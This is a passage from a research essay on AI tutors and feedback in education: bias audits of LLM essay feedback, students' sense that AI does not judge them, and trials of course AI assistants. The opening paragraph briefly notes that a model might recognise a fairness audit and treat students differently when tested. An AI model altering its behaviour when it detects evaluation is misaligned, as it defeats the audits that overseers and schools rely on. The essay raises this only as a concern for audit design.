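Models are probably less likely to recognize an audit that submits one essay at a time. The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested never called requests about single applications fairness tests when describing them in their own words. But the only hint in those applications was a name, and the sentence "the student is Black", which Tan and colleagues used, is a much stronger one. A model that recognized a test might treat students more equally than usual, or it might overcompensate and praise the Black student more. Repeating the essay test with an open question about the purpose of each prompt would show whether current models recognize it.

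### What a credible audit needs

A school district that wants to know whether its feedback tool gives Black students less criticism should test it with the cues the tool receives in use, such as names on essays, fields from the student database and the students' dialect. The test needs several names for each group, because any one name may also suggest an age, a social class or a religion.

An audit should also test the finished tool with the settings that schools use, because finding no bias in one model is weak evidence about a tool that runs on another. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) compared 24 combinations of models and settings. None of its 1,386 comparisons between patient groups remained significant after correction, but the share of responses that gave the same reference patient a high dose of opioids ranged from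 6% to 93%.

The district also needs a repeat run on unchanged essays, like the one Du and colleagues used. Before it starts, it should write down its main comparison so that it can't pick out a chance difference afterwards. It should also write down the smallest gap that would matter, such as one missing suggestion in every five essays.

The district can then check whether its method would detect such a gap. Vohra and Ravikiran did this by adding artificial gaps of known size to their triage rankings. Their analysis recovered 96% of the largest gap and 76% of one half that size, but it could not reliably distinguish the two smallest from zero. The district could delete one suggestion from a fifth of one group's comments and see whether its analysis detects the loss.

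The results should include the raw gap, in suggestions per essay, next to any effect size or standardised bias score. In Lukk's benchmark, for example, all 14 models scored at least 0.85 out of 1 for how stable their treatment of different groups was between obvious and disguised tests, although the average racial gap in dollars more than tripled. The scores were high because they compare the change with the variation among all the payments, which depended far more on why people needed money than on their group.

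None of this measures how the comments affect students. To measure that, the district could randomly assign students to receive comments written with or without information about the student, then let them revise their essays. Teachers who don't know which kind of comments a student received would grade the revisions, along with a later essay written without the tool. The trial would need many students, especially to detect whether the effect differs between Black and white students.

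## Students' reports that AI does not judge them

Some students say they like AI because it doesn't judge them, even though an LLM may change its comments when a prompt describes the student as Black or as a girl. In Axios' *What chatbot mentors can't give you*, the Harvard computer scientist David Malan says students describe his course's AI tutor as endlessly patient, with "no question too dumb" for it.

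There is a strong argument for taking such reports seriously. Suppose a student in the sixth week of a calculus course has forgotten what a function is. Asking would reveal to the lecturer and 80 classmates that she has been lost for a month, so she keeps quiet and understands even less of the next lecture. If she is one of three women in the room, she may also worry that a basic question would confirm a stereotype some of the others hold about women and mathematics. At home she can ask a chatbot without anyone knowing. If this is typical, AI is most helpful to the students whom people are most likely to underestimate, and it could do a lot of good even if its answers were slightly biased.

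### Why asking for help can feel risky

The psychology behind the argument is decades older than LLMs. In a study of 203 seventh- and eighth-graders in mathematics classes, Ryan and Pintrich (1997) found that those who doubted their own ability felt more threatened by asking for help and were more likely to avoid it. Merikko and Silvola (2024), in *An AI Agent Facilitating Student Help-Seeking*, summarise a related finding that students who want to master a subject ask for help more readily than those who mainly want to perform well, who may fear being judged.

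Students who don't ask for help may be the ones who would gain most from it. *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support* (Gray and Hobbs, 2026) cites research in which confident students were more likely to seek help but benefited least from it. Among students with little confidence, seeking help was associated with better results.

Fear is only one reason students don't ask for help. Qayyum (2018), in *Student help-seeking attitudes and behaviors in a digital era*, analysed the attitudes of 438 college students with factor analysis, a method that groups questionnaire items people tend to answer alike. The analysis found six factors: a sense of threat, how useful students found their peers, how much they trusted their peers, what they thought of the instructor, what they thought of the course, and whether they preferred to work alone. A student who prefers to work alone might like a chatbot even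 if they have never feared anyone's opinion.

The part of the argument about women in mathematics relies on stereotype threat, the idea that people do worse when they worry about confirming a stereotype about their group. In experiments published in 1995, Steele and Aronson adjusted for earlier test scores and found that Black undergraduates at Stanford did worse on difficult verbal questions when told that the test measured ability. White undergraduates did about equally well whether or not they were told this.

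Psychologists dispute how large and how general the effect of stereotype threat is. In 2015, Flore and Wicherts reviewed the experiments on girls and mathematics and found a small average effect (*d* of about 0.2) and signs that unsuccessful studies had gone unpublished. In 2018, Flore, Mulder and Wicherts reported a test of more than 2,000 Dutch secondary school students, using a method and analysis fixed in advance, and found no effect on girls' scores. Defenders reply that the effect needs particular conditions, such as a very hard test and students who care about the subject.

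That dispute is about test scores. A girl could score as well as ever and still avoid asking questions in class because she doesn't want to confirm a stereotype. The failed replication therefore doesn't refute the claim about asking questions, and the successful experiments give it little support.

In an experiment that Karabenick and Knapp published in 1988, students were much more likely to ask for help with a task when the help came from a computer than when it came from a person. The experiment measured actual requests, so it is better evidence on this point than most recent surveys.

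Karabenick and Knapp's 1988 computer could hardly hold a conversation. An LLM that writes "Good question, let's work through it together" seems much more human, which may bring back some of the fear of being judged. Kim, in *When do humanlike virtual assistants help or hinder online*, describes research on people who believe that ability is fixed. When a task seemed to measure achievement, they avoided help that felt as if it came from "someone" rather than "something". The Association for Psychological Science's *Will I Look Dumb?* explains that such people worry about what their performance shows about them. They are therefore the students a chatbot would have to reassure.

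### How many students say it

The largest recent survey, *Comparing Generative AI and teacher feedback* (Henderson, Bearman and colleagues, 2025), analysed answers from 6,960 students at four Australian universities, collected between August and October 2024. *Uni students are using AI to 'ask stupid questions'* (De Mello Heredia) reports that 49% of the students used AI for feedback on their work. Of these, 84% found AI feedback helpful and 82% found teachers' feedback helpful, but only 60% considered AI feedback trustworthy, compared with 90% for teachers' feedback.

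The evidence on judgement comes from 8,642 open-ended responses, as none of those percentages concerns it. One student wrote that AI allows "stupid questions that I'm too ashamed to ask my teacher". Henderson and colleagues report that students saw asking AI as less risky than asking teachers, and also valued its speed, availability and the amount of feedback it gave. These responses show that some students feel this way, but not what proportion do.

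Half of the students did not use AI for feedback, and 28% of that half (about 980 people, or one in seven of all students) did not know that they could. Buckingham Shum and Girdler (2025), in *GenAI vs teachers who do students trust for feedback*, add that few students at the time would have tried a chatbot built around their own course materials, and that doing so might change their views considerably.

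Researchers at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte surveyed 460 students in the spring of 2024 and published the results in the journal *TechTrends* (Maxwell, Oyarzun, Kim and Bong, 2025). In *The Secret Reason So Many College Students Are Relying on AI*, Al-Sibai reports that many of these students prefer AI because it doesn't judge them as a human teacher or tutor would, but she notes that the study gave no percentage for this. She also reports that 40.2% of the students used AI in their studies very frequently and 38.9% occasionally.

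The survey's design made it unlikely to show how many students felt that AI did not judge them. In *Generative AI Tools Adapted by Higher Education Students*, Bong, Oyarzun and colleagues (2025) describe three scales they developed to measure students' readiness to use AI and its perceived benefits and challenges. The benefits scale covers effectiveness and "empowerment". A student could get the same high empowerment score because AI spares her embarrassment or because it fixes her code at midnight. Many answers to the open questions were also unusable, and only 293 of the 460 remained when the team analysed which tools students used and why.

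In interviews for *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026), a study of mathematics tutoring, a student called Amy said she was scared that the teacher would mock her for a "dumb question". The researchers concluded that a private channel matters most when a first explanation has failed and students may not dare to ask a second or third question. International students interviewed for *Understanding How International Students in the U.S. Are Using Conversational AI* (2026) worried about bothering people with repeated questions, and one feared seeming like "a creep". They knew that AI could be wrong but accepted that risk to avoid the social risk of asking people.

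Few students mention judgement when researchers don't ask about it. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) sorted cybersecurity students' comments on an AI tutor into categories. Eight comments mentioned less fear of judgement when asking basic questions. By comparison, 258 called the tutor helpful for the task, 174 called it unhelpful, and 98 complained that it repeated itself. Embarrassed students may not volunteer that they are, so the count of eight is probably too low. Still, most of these students seem to have cared more about whether the answers worked.

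### Willingness to ask and questions asked

Gaskin, Blondeel and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbots Mitigate Help-Seeking Avoidance*, studied chatbots as anonymous teaching assistants in an introductory information systems course, with particular attention to introverted and under-represented students. They attribute these students' reluctance to ask for help to stereotype threat and concern about how they appear to others. The abstract reports that the chatbots significantly increased students' willingness to seek help, but it does not report how many questions they asked. The result therefore supports a change in attitude rather than in behaviour, since students who say they would ask a chatbot for help may never use it.

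Gray and Hobbs's study has a similar limit. They tested Beacon, a chatbot that answers from a module's own teaching materials, with British computing students. Before the test, 62.5% of the students said they sometimes avoided asking for help when they needed it, and 75% reported anxiety when they did not understand a topic. Yet they were generally comfortable asking lecturers, and most preferred to try a problem alone first, so independence may explain some of the avoidance. The students then worked through six tasks set by the researchers, so the study can't show whether they would have asked Beacon anything on their own.

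The 62.5% figure also does not fit the paper's stated sample of 15 students, since 62.5% of 15 is not a whole number. It would fit 8 or 16 students, and in either case one student's answer would change it by at least six points.

### Gender, race and earlier achievement

If AI removes a fear that stereotypes make worse, it should help stereotyped students more than others. The best evidence for this concerns gender. In *How Can Chatbots Improve the Gender Gap in Information Systems?*, Leavitt, Corbin and colleagues studied 136 women and men who had a chatbot tutor in an introductory programming course. They found that using the chatbot raised all students' confidence in their ability, and women's more than men's. The study relied on students' own reports of how much they used the chatbot, but a second study measured use from the chatbot's logs and reached the same conclusion.

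This fits the argument, but low confidence and fear of judgement are different things. Women who started with less confidence may have gained more because the chatbot helped them write programs that ran. Asking the same students how they felt about putting questions to the chatbot and to the instructor would help separate the two explanations.

In Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* (2026), a survey of 1,433 US students, 27% of men and 17% of women used AI daily in their coursework. If fear of judgement were the main reason for using AI, and women felt it more, we would expect the opposite. However, students in business, technology and engineering use AI most, and the mix of men and women in those fields may account for part of the gap. Daily use also includes many tasks that do not involve asking for help.

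There is almost no evidence on whether these reports differ by race. The public accounts of the Australian survey give no breakdown by race or gender. The Charlotte team compared demographic groups, but only on its scales for readiness, benefits and challenges. Gaskin and colleagues' category of under-represented students could combine groups with quite different experiences, such as white women and Black men.

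Earlier achievement is nearly as hard to assess, because researchers tend to ask about confidence instead. Briefly's *Students Who Lack Academic Confidence More Likely to Use AI* reports on a University of Southern California survey of 1,000 US college students. Students who felt less confident in a course, or who did not engage with their peers, were more likely to turn to AI, as the argument predicts. But a student with excellent grades can lack confidence, and a student with poor grades and few friends on the course may use a chatbot because they have nobody else to ask.

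### Feeling unjudged and being unjudged

An experiment from November 2026 shows that a feeling of not being judged can be far from the facts. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) gave 27 computer science students two tutoring sessions by text chat. They told the students that one tutor was human and the other an AI, but the same experienced instructor taught both sessions from the same guidelines. The students explained what short pieces of Python code did, and the tutor assessed their explanations and gave hints.

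In interviews, five students said they had felt more pressure or anxiety with the tutor labelled "human". One felt free to make mistakes repeatedly with the tutor labelled "AI" because it "wouldn't judge". This relief came from the label, since a person was reading and assessing every one of those mistakes.

Those five were a minority, and the questionnaires showed no general preference for the "AI". The table gives the median scores.

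| What students rated | Maximum | "Human" tutor | "AI" tutor | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for their own choices | 36 | 29 | 27 | 0.079 |
| Sense of competence | 12 | 10 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Connection with the tutor | 24 | 19 | 16 | 0.038 |
| Enjoyment | 12 | 11 | 10 | 0.048 |

Corrected for four comparisons, the significance threshold is 0.0125, and none of the differences meets it. Vu and colleagues did not check whether students believed the labels, and several students remarked that the "human" sounded like an AI, so the true differences may be larger. The interviews suggest a drawback alongside the relief, since eleven students doubted that an AI could offer real care or connection. Pressure was not always harmful, as one student said that knowing a human was there made them try harder.

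Judging a student can mean thinking less of them, or treating their work differently because of who they are. An LLM can treat a student's work differently without forming a low opinion of them, and the student, who sees only one set of comments, cannot tell. Buckingham Shum and Girdler report that the Australian students valued AI feedback partly because they found it more objective, meaning less biased. The students could not check this, and Tan and colleagues' essay test gives a reason to doubt it.

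Biased feedback may even feel kinder. If a model gives a Black student more praise and less criticism than it gives others for the same essay, she may well describe it as safe and non-judgemental. Buckingham Shum and Girdler list a less negative tone among the things students liked. The group whose work an AI tool fails to criticise could therefore give it excellent ratings for not judging them, so a school can't use such ratings in place of a counterfactual audit.

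Some school chatbots let teachers read students' conversations, so a question hidden from classmates may still reach the teacher whose opinion the student fears. If the student finds this out mid-year, the chatbot may lose whatever advantage it had.

### A preference is not yet a lower barrier

People can turn to AI more for embarrassing questions and still prefer a person overall. In *Overcoming the Stigma Barrier*, Bojd, Garimella and Yin (2024) report online experiments and a field experiment in which participants generally preferred human experts to chatbots, but less strongly in situations that carried a stigma. Concern about anonymity, not privacy, explained the change. In the study of international students, those surveyed strongly preferred humans, but some of those interviewed described using AI to avoid looking foolish.

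AI lowers a barrier only if students ask questions that they would otherwise have kept to themselves. A student who asks a chatbot on Tuesday instead of a teaching assistant on Thursday gets an answer two days sooner, but she hasn't asked any more questions. *AI feedback-seeking and learning engagement in art education* proposes that students who avoid asking people are more likely to seek feedback from AI because they still need feedback. Even if the two behaviors were strongly linked, either could cause the other, since students who get used to a chatbot may stop going to office hours.

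Convenience could also explain much of this behaviour. Chris Hess, who directs AI strategy at the education company Pearson, told Axios that most interactions with its AI tutors happen after 5 p.m., when no professor is holding office hours. A student who asks a chatbot at 11 p.m. might have been willing to ask a person if one had been available.

A university could separate these explanations by randomly assigning students to a chatbot, a teaching assistant who sees their names, or a teaching assistant who doesn't, all with the same hours and speed of reply. It would count all the questions students asked, including those to lecturers and friends. If the assistant who couldn't see names got as many basic questions as the chatbot, the benefit would come from anonymity, which a university can offer without AI.

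Educational psychologists distinguish asking for help to understand from asking for the answer. McQuiston (2025) reports that most of the American students in the University of Southern California's survey used AI for quick answers unless a professor steered them towards deeper use. A student who is no longer embarrassed to ask AI for help may still not understand the maths if she only types "solve 4b".

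Chatbots might also make it easier for students to approach people. Some international students used AI to rehearse or check what they wanted to say to someone. *ChatGPT Told Me to Say It* (2025) describes a pilot in which students who were anxious about speaking in class practised with chatbots so that they could later contribute on their own. The pilot had only four participants, but it tested the more useful outcome, which is whether students go on to contribute without the chatbot. Julia Freeland-Fisher of the Clayton Christensen Institute, a think tank, told Axios that students who only ever ask a chatbot miss contact with people who might later recommend them for a job.

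### Being judged for using AI

Students can also fear being judged for using AI. In a 2025 survey of about 1,000 British undergraduates by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, roughly half said that the risk of being accused of cheating put them off using it. The fear has some basis. Al-Sibai mentions teachers who run students' work through detection software that sometimes flags human writing as AI-generated.

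Experiments with adults at work suggest that the stigma of using AI goes beyond cheating. Reif, Larrick and Soll reported in 2025 that people expected colleagues to see them as lazier and less competent if they used AI, and that observers did judge AI users more harshly. If the same is true in universities, a student who asks a chatbot questions to avoid looking stupid may want to hide that she used it. She might not tell the lecturer that she has read three AI explanations and still doesn't understand, although knowing this would help the lecturer a great deal.

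This stigma could also affect some students more than others. A teacher who expects little of a student may be quicker to suspect AI when that student hands in good work. Researchers could test this by showing teachers the same strong essay under different names and asking how likely it is that the student used AI.

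## What students did when given an AI tutor

There is still little evidence from usage logs and experiments on whether students ask an AI for help, as distinct from surveys of how they feel about asking. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, searched a collection of more than 800 papers and found only 20 with strong causal evidence. None of the 20 was a high-quality study of American school students. Larger American trials appeared later in 2026, and in most of them students made little use of the tutor.

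### A university trial with 30 instructors

The University of Maryland developed an AI study assistant and planned to offer it to all 40,000 of its students. Its provost first asked Jing Liu, who directs a centre for educational data science there, to study it (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports the results of the trial, which ran in autumn 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in subjects from mathematics and biology to English.

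The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, and randomly chose which instructors in each group would add the assistant to their course pages. Fifteen instructors got it and 15 taught without it. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials that the instructor had selected. By default it answered questions directly. Instructors could switch it to a tutoring mode that guides students towards an answer, but only two had that mode on at the end of the term. Students did not have to use the assistant.

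Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections where students had access to the AI tutor than in sections of the same course without it. If the standard deviation of grades is 0.9 points on the four-point scale, that is about a third of a point, or roughly the difference between a B and a B-minus. Students with access also viewed fewer course pages (by 0.37 standard deviations), were active on fewer days (0.51) and took part much less in online activities (0.90). Their homework scores were no better, and were worse on some estimates.

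Fewer page views may be harmless, because a student who asks the assistant about a deadline doesn't need to open the syllabus. Lower participation is harder to explain this way, because that measure covers discussion replies, quizzes and submitted assignments, and students who use the assistant still have to hand in their assignments.

### A large effect with few users

Only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those had a single session. Bartanen (2026), an education professor, quotes these figures from the paper in his critique, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement*, and notes that most of the use came from one or two science or technology courses. He argues that such large effects are not believable with so little use.

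If the effects are real, most of them must have reached students in some way other than through their own use of the assistant. Only 15% of the students used it. If it harmed only them, each would have to lose about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 divided by 0.15) to pull the average for all students down by 0.37. That is more than two letter grades, roughly from a B-plus to a D, and many of these students had opened the assistant only once. For participation, each user would have to lose six standard deviations.

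Liu and colleagues look for another explanation in the wider AI environment. *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026) briefly summarizes their reasoning, but it comes from a newsletter hostile to AI in schools and needs some caution. It reports that grades also fell among students who never used the assistant, and that the assistant's presence may have made AI in general seem more expected or permissible. A student could then have ignored the assistant and used ChatGPT for the homework. If so, a survey should show that students in those sections used other chatbots more than students in the comparison sections did.

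A more mundane explanation is that the instructors differed. The researchers randomised the 30 instructors rather than the 2,379 students. Instructors decide how many quizzes and discussions to put online and usually grade their own sections, and these instructors knew whether they had the assistant. If a few of the 15 who got it happened to be strict graders who ran little of their course online, grades and participation would both be lower in their sections even if nobody had opened the assistant. Random assignment evens out such differences across hundreds of instructors but can easily fail to across 30. Comparing each instructor's sections with those they taught a year earlier would remove much of this uncertainty.

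The estimate for grades is also less certain than it appears in the abstract of the October release, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (2026), which gives only the headline figure. Across all the courses, including those matched only with similar ones, the loss was smaller, at 0.29 standard deviations, and significant only at the 10% level. That implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to slightly above zero. So the trial is fairly good evidence that adding this assistant did not raise grades by a useful amount, but much weaker evidence that it lowered them by a third of a point.

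### The same researcher's study of middle schools

Liu released a more favourable study in the same month. Barshay reports that 6,000 middle school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to Goblins, a maths practice website, during the 2025–26 school year. Teachers assigned the problems, and an AI tutor helped students step by step by text, speech or drawing on a virtual whiteboard. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the year-end test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all. Accelerate, the nonprofit that commissioned the study, equates this to about three extra months of learning.

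This study was not randomised. As Barshay notes, the students who practised more may have been more motivated and might have done better even without Goblins.

The two results are also less contradictory than they look, because the Maryland trial compared all students who had access with all who did not, while the Arizona study compared frequent users with the rest. Even if the Maryland assistant had raised its users' grades by 0.11 standard deviations, the average for all students with access would have risen by less than 0.02, which is too little for any trial of that size to detect.

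The two tools also differed in how much students used them. Half of the Arizona students solved at least two problems a week, though only 6% spent half an hour a week on the site. Their teachers had assigned the work, so students did not first have to decide to look for help. Liu also thinks students liked talking aloud to a cartoon version of their teacher, which could answer them. "It was like talking to your own teacher," he told Barshay. This is only Liu's impression, but if he is right, it counts against the idea that a tutor works best when it seems least human. A tutor that resembled their teacher should have put off students who mainly wanted to get away from their teachers' judgement.

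### Counting the questions

A trial in Tennessee comes closest to showing what students ask when a tutor is always available. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed 18 middle schools for two years. Within each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy, a website with exercises and videos, during daily remedial mathematics sessions. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, was one click away on every exercise and gave hints and questions instead of answers. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which in most schools included some other practice software.

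Students in the chosen grades gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. The extra practice could account for the whole gain, so the AI may have contributed little. Each hour of practice added about 0.007 standard deviations. An earlier study of Khan Academy without its AI tutor, Khanmigo, had found gains of 0.005 per hour on average and 0.009 in the classrooms that used their practice time best.

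For the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched 563 students' messages with their exercise records. Of these students, 96% wrote to Khanmigo at least once, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. The table shows what the messages contained. Its examples are the researchers' paraphrases, except for the button, which students clicked instead of typing.

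| Kind of message | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% | "6 x 8" |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer." |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
| Minimal reply or request for the answer | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Off-task | 9.3% | "say a joke" |

The published averages imply that each student sent about 160 messages between August and May, about 23 of which contained a question or a step of reasoning. A few heavy users raise both averages, so a typical student's figures were lower. Still, some students asked "what is perpendicular?", a question that a 13-year-old might not want to ask in front of others.

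In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo more visible by having it open by itself shortly after the page loaded, but the share of sessions with a message did not detectably change. Oreopoulos and Low report that Khan Academy's leaders admitted Khanmigo had been "a non-event" for most students, who often struggled to put their questions into words. A private channel doesn't solve that problem, because a student who has no idea why her answer is wrong may not know what to type.

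Younger children used an AI tutor even less when left to themselves. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two randomised trials of an AI reading and writing platform in elementary schools. Nearly half of the children who were meant to use it alone never did, despite having time set aside, and the others averaged two to five minutes a week. An in-person tutor whose job was to keep children engaged, without teaching them, added one to four minutes, but achievement did not improve.

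The Maryland students asked for different things. L O L G O P breaks down 3,460 requests to the assistant. Students wanted information, explanations or solutions in 73.8% of them, practice or test preparation in 11.3%, and help navigating the course in 7.6%. Only 0.7%, or about 24 requests, asked for feedback on the student's own work, so biased comments on essays would hardly have come up. Bias in explanations would have mattered far more.

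If about half of the 2,379 students had access to the assistant, around 180 used it. The 3,460 requests then average about 19 per user over the term, but fewer than three per student with access.

Using an AI tutor more often may not help students learn more. *Interact More, Learn More*, a randomised trial in an introductory marketing course, compared students who had an AI tutor with students taught conventionally and found no significant differences in interest, confidence or performance. Among students with the tutor, how often they used it made no difference to those outcomes.

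### Which students used the tutors

If people's low expectations keep some students quiet, those students should be especially keen to use a private AI tutor. The Maryland trial gives this a little support. Hispanic students were more likely than White students to use the assistant. Students with better high school grades generally used it less than those in the bottom quarter, though not all of these differences were significant.

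This reverses a common pattern in educational technology. Oreopoulos and Low cite research in which advantaged families take up optional resources more often and the students who need a platform least use it most. But the Maryland pattern is based on perhaps 180 users, most of them in one or two courses, and weaker students may use a tutor more simply because they need more help. Students with jobs may also be unable to attend office hours. The usage figures don't show whether students used the tutor for these reasons or out of fear.

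More use by a group does not mean that the group benefits. In Maryland, the estimated loss in grades for first-generation students, whose parents did not go to college, was more than twice the loss for other students. Liu and colleagues rightly treat this as a concern, but it is one of several contrasts in a trial that found little other evidence of differences between groups, and all the doubts about the main estimate apply to it too. So few students used the assistant that first-generation students' own conversations with it can hardly explain their larger loss.

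In Tennessee, nearly half of the students in the comparison grades were Black and about a fifth were Hispanic. The effect on achievement did not differ detectably by students' characteristics or earlier scores, but the trial could rule out only large differences. Goblins seems to have reached some English learners and students with disabilities, whom schools often find hard to engage. Liu suspects that speech helped, because the tutor could speak and understand Spanish and six other languages. That benefit depends on how well the software recognises these children's speech, and it does not always do so well.

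There is even less evidence on gender. The closest result is from *Let's Chat* (2022), an experiment in large university courses with a chatbot that did not use generative AI. The chatbot's messages raised final grades in general, and in a microeconomics course, women who received them had final grades seven percentage points higher than women who did not. The effects were otherwise similar across groups, so the result for this one course could be due to chance. It is also a result about grades, and does not show that women asked the chatbot more questions than men did.

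### Do questions to an AI replace questions to people?

Suppose that in a class of 100, 20 students ask the instructor five questions each during the term and the other 80 ask nothing. The university adds an AI tutor, which receives 60 questions. Perhaps they come from the 20 students who were already asking, and who now put 40 questions to the instructor instead of 100. Or perhaps 30 of the silent students ask the tutor two questions each, and the instructor still gets 100. The tutor's log contains 60 questions in both cases, but only in the second has anyone overcome a reluctance to ask. (These numbers are invented.)

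The Maryland survey points towards the first case. Students who used the assistant were more likely than nonusers in the same classrooms to report asking their instructors fewer questions about course content and sending them fewer messages. A student who had never asked anything could hardly report asking less, so at least some users had probably been willing to approach a person before.

This comparison is not randomised, though. A student who was losing interest in the course might have both stopped writing to the instructor and turned to the assistant for quick answers, without one causing the other. The survey also relies on students' memory of how often they asked.

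The trial provides only limited evidence about students' contact with classmates. Participation fell sharply in the sections with the assistant, but the measure combines replies in online discussions with quizzes and assignments, so the total does not show how much less students talked to one another.

In *Let's Chat*, by contrast, a chatbot's messages increased students' use of academic support, such as tutoring. The difference may be that this chatbot contacted students first, whereas the Maryland assistant waited for their questions. A developer could combine the two approaches, for instance by having an AI tutor mention the next office hours when a student asks about the same topic for the third time, though it is unclear whether students would then go.

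When students ask an AI instead of their instructors, the instructors also learn less about what students find difficult. The Maryland system partly made up for this by showing instructors what types of question students were asking, so they could adjust their teaching.

Two registered trials may provide better evidence. *AI Tutor in the Business Economics Classroom* is designed to record students' use of an AI tutor, their attendance and their use of other resources. *The Impact of Customized AI Tutoring on Group Learning* will study how AI tutoring affects college students who work in groups, and is due to finish in June 2028.

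### Access to a tutor and fear of judgement

None of these trials tests the effect of fear of judgement. The Maryland and Tennessee trials compare students who were offered a tutor with students who were not, so they cannot separate the effect of not being judged from that of convenience. The Arizona study compares heavier and lighter users. *Access is Not Enough* tests human encouragement, and *Let's Chat* tests automated messages.

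The closest tests of fear are still the two experiments that varied whether help seemed to come from a person or a machine. Karabenick and Knapp counted requests for help, but they did so long before LLMs existed. Vu and colleagues did not test whether their labels led anyone to seek help.

The Tennessee logs count somewhat against the strongest version of the argument. Students could type a question without saying it in front of the group, and most still asked nothing after most of their mistakes. If fear of other people had been the main obstacle, students should have asked more questions than that. However, they sat in groups of about four to eight with a teacher in the room, and some may have asked the teacher instead, which the logs would not record.

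A British trial that Oreopoulos and Low describe suggests that AI can be useful even when students think a person is reading their messages. Google DeepMind and the mathematics platform Eedi ran it in five secondary schools. When a student's answer revealed a misconception, the platform opened a chat with a tutor whom it presented as human. In some sessions an AI drafted the tutor's messages and an expert checked them before sending, and in others a human tutor wrote them alone. Students in the AI sessions did at least as well as the others. Since they thought they were talking to a person, relief from human judgement can't explain the result. The platform opened the chat, so shy students did not have to start the conversation.

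To test whether AI gets silent students to ask questions, researchers need to know who was silent beforehand. That would be hard to learn from most log studies because, as *Not All Students Engage Alike* (2026) points out, they cover a few courses at a single institution, mainly in science and technology. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a trial that first identifies students who ask no questions and then compares an AI tutor with an anonymous way to ask a person. The business economics trial could partly answer the question. Its students get the tutor only after the midterm exam, so if the records cover the first half of the term, the researcher could identify students who had not sought help by then and see how many of them write to the tutor.
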